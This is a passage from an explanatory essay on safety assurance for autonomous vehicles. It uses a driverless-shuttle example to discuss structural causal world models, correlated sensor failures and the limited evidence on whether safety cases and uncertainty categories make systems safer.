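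A *world model* is an internal representation that an AI system uses to anticipate how its surroundings will change. Most are built for prediction. Zou argues that prediction is not enough for a safety case, which must also establish what would happen if conditions changed.

Suppose the shuttle's logs show that it fails to detect one pedestrian in 10,000 in clear weather, but only one in 20,000 in fog. A model trained on these logs to predict detection failures from the weather would predict fewer in fog. The rate is lower in fog because the operator limits the shuttle to 5 kilometres an hour in those conditions. If the operator lifted that limit because fog appeared safe, the shuttle could fail to detect many more pedestrians.

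*Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2026) proposes a model that represents causes explicitly. A *structural causal model* has a variable for each relevant condition and a rule for how that variable depends on its direct causes. To work out the effect of a change, engineers fix one variable, ignore whatever normally determines it, and recalculate everything that depends on it. In the shuttle's model, fog would affect misses both directly, by hiding people, and indirectly, through the speed limit. If the team fixed the speed at 10 kilometres an hour and set the weather to fog, it would find no data for that combination. The model can't supply the missing number, but it shows the team which track test to run.

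The proposed models describe the conditions under which a system can operate safely, using causal links, probabilities and rules that a computer can check. Zou and colleagues intend them for hazard analysis, deriving requirements and monitoring during operation. If the shuttle's three branches shared one such model, "night" would have one definition, and a change to it would apply to every claim that depends on it.

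In a related proposal, *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) would require a learned world model to expose its uncertainty and unsupported premises to whoever checks the system's safety. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, reviews 163 works and concludes that accurate prediction alone does not establish safety, because an error in observation, memory, planning or another stage can still lead to an unsafe decision.

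A causal model can still leave out the mirror. If it lists light and weather as the only shared causes of camera and scanner errors, it implies that the two sensors fail independently when light and weather are the same. The calculation would again give one collision in a million encounters, and the causal diagram would appear to support that figure.

The model does make that assumption easier to test. If the two sensors fail together more often than the model allows, the model probably omits a common cause, and the team can search the footage for it. But at one camera miss per 10,000 encounters, the 30,000 encounters would contain about three misses, far too few for this test. Anything a shared model omits is also missing from every branch built on it, so the team should keep at least one source of evidence that doesn't use the model, such as reviewers who watch raw footage without a list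 of categories.

In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) identify several extensions to conventional safety assurance and expect that combining them in one framework "may go some way" to reducing the gaps.

### Do the categories improve safety cases?

Researchers have barely established what safety cases achieve, so it is hard to say whether sorting uncertainty into three kinds improves them. Habli and colleagues found little serious research on whether the money and effort spent on safety cases would do more good elsewhere. The main study they cite relied on published literature and interviews, and they describe reports of successful large projects as little more than detailed anecdotes.

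Safety cases, like most other safety activities, lack good evidence that they work, but Habli and colleagues don't conclude that they are ineffective. Few companies publish their safety cases, controlled studies are lacking, and no manager is likely to pay to put the same system through two safety processes so that researchers can compare them. Habli and colleagues therefore want researchers to first observe how engineers really work, and then test rival explanations of how a safety case might help or do harm.

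Burton and Herd support the categories with reasoning and a worked table, and call their paper an initial step. They leave applying the framework to systems of differing complexity to future work. Those applications may produce widely varying answers, as Krayer von Krauss and colleagues reported for Walker's related scheme.

The argument for the three categories is still fairly strong. A team that classifies every doubt as statistical will respond to the mirror with more track runs, and the calculation shows that those runs would not reduce the risk. But a team may not need the categories to avoid this mistake, because a good list of defeaters, written by people who didn't design the shuttle, might lead to the same tests.
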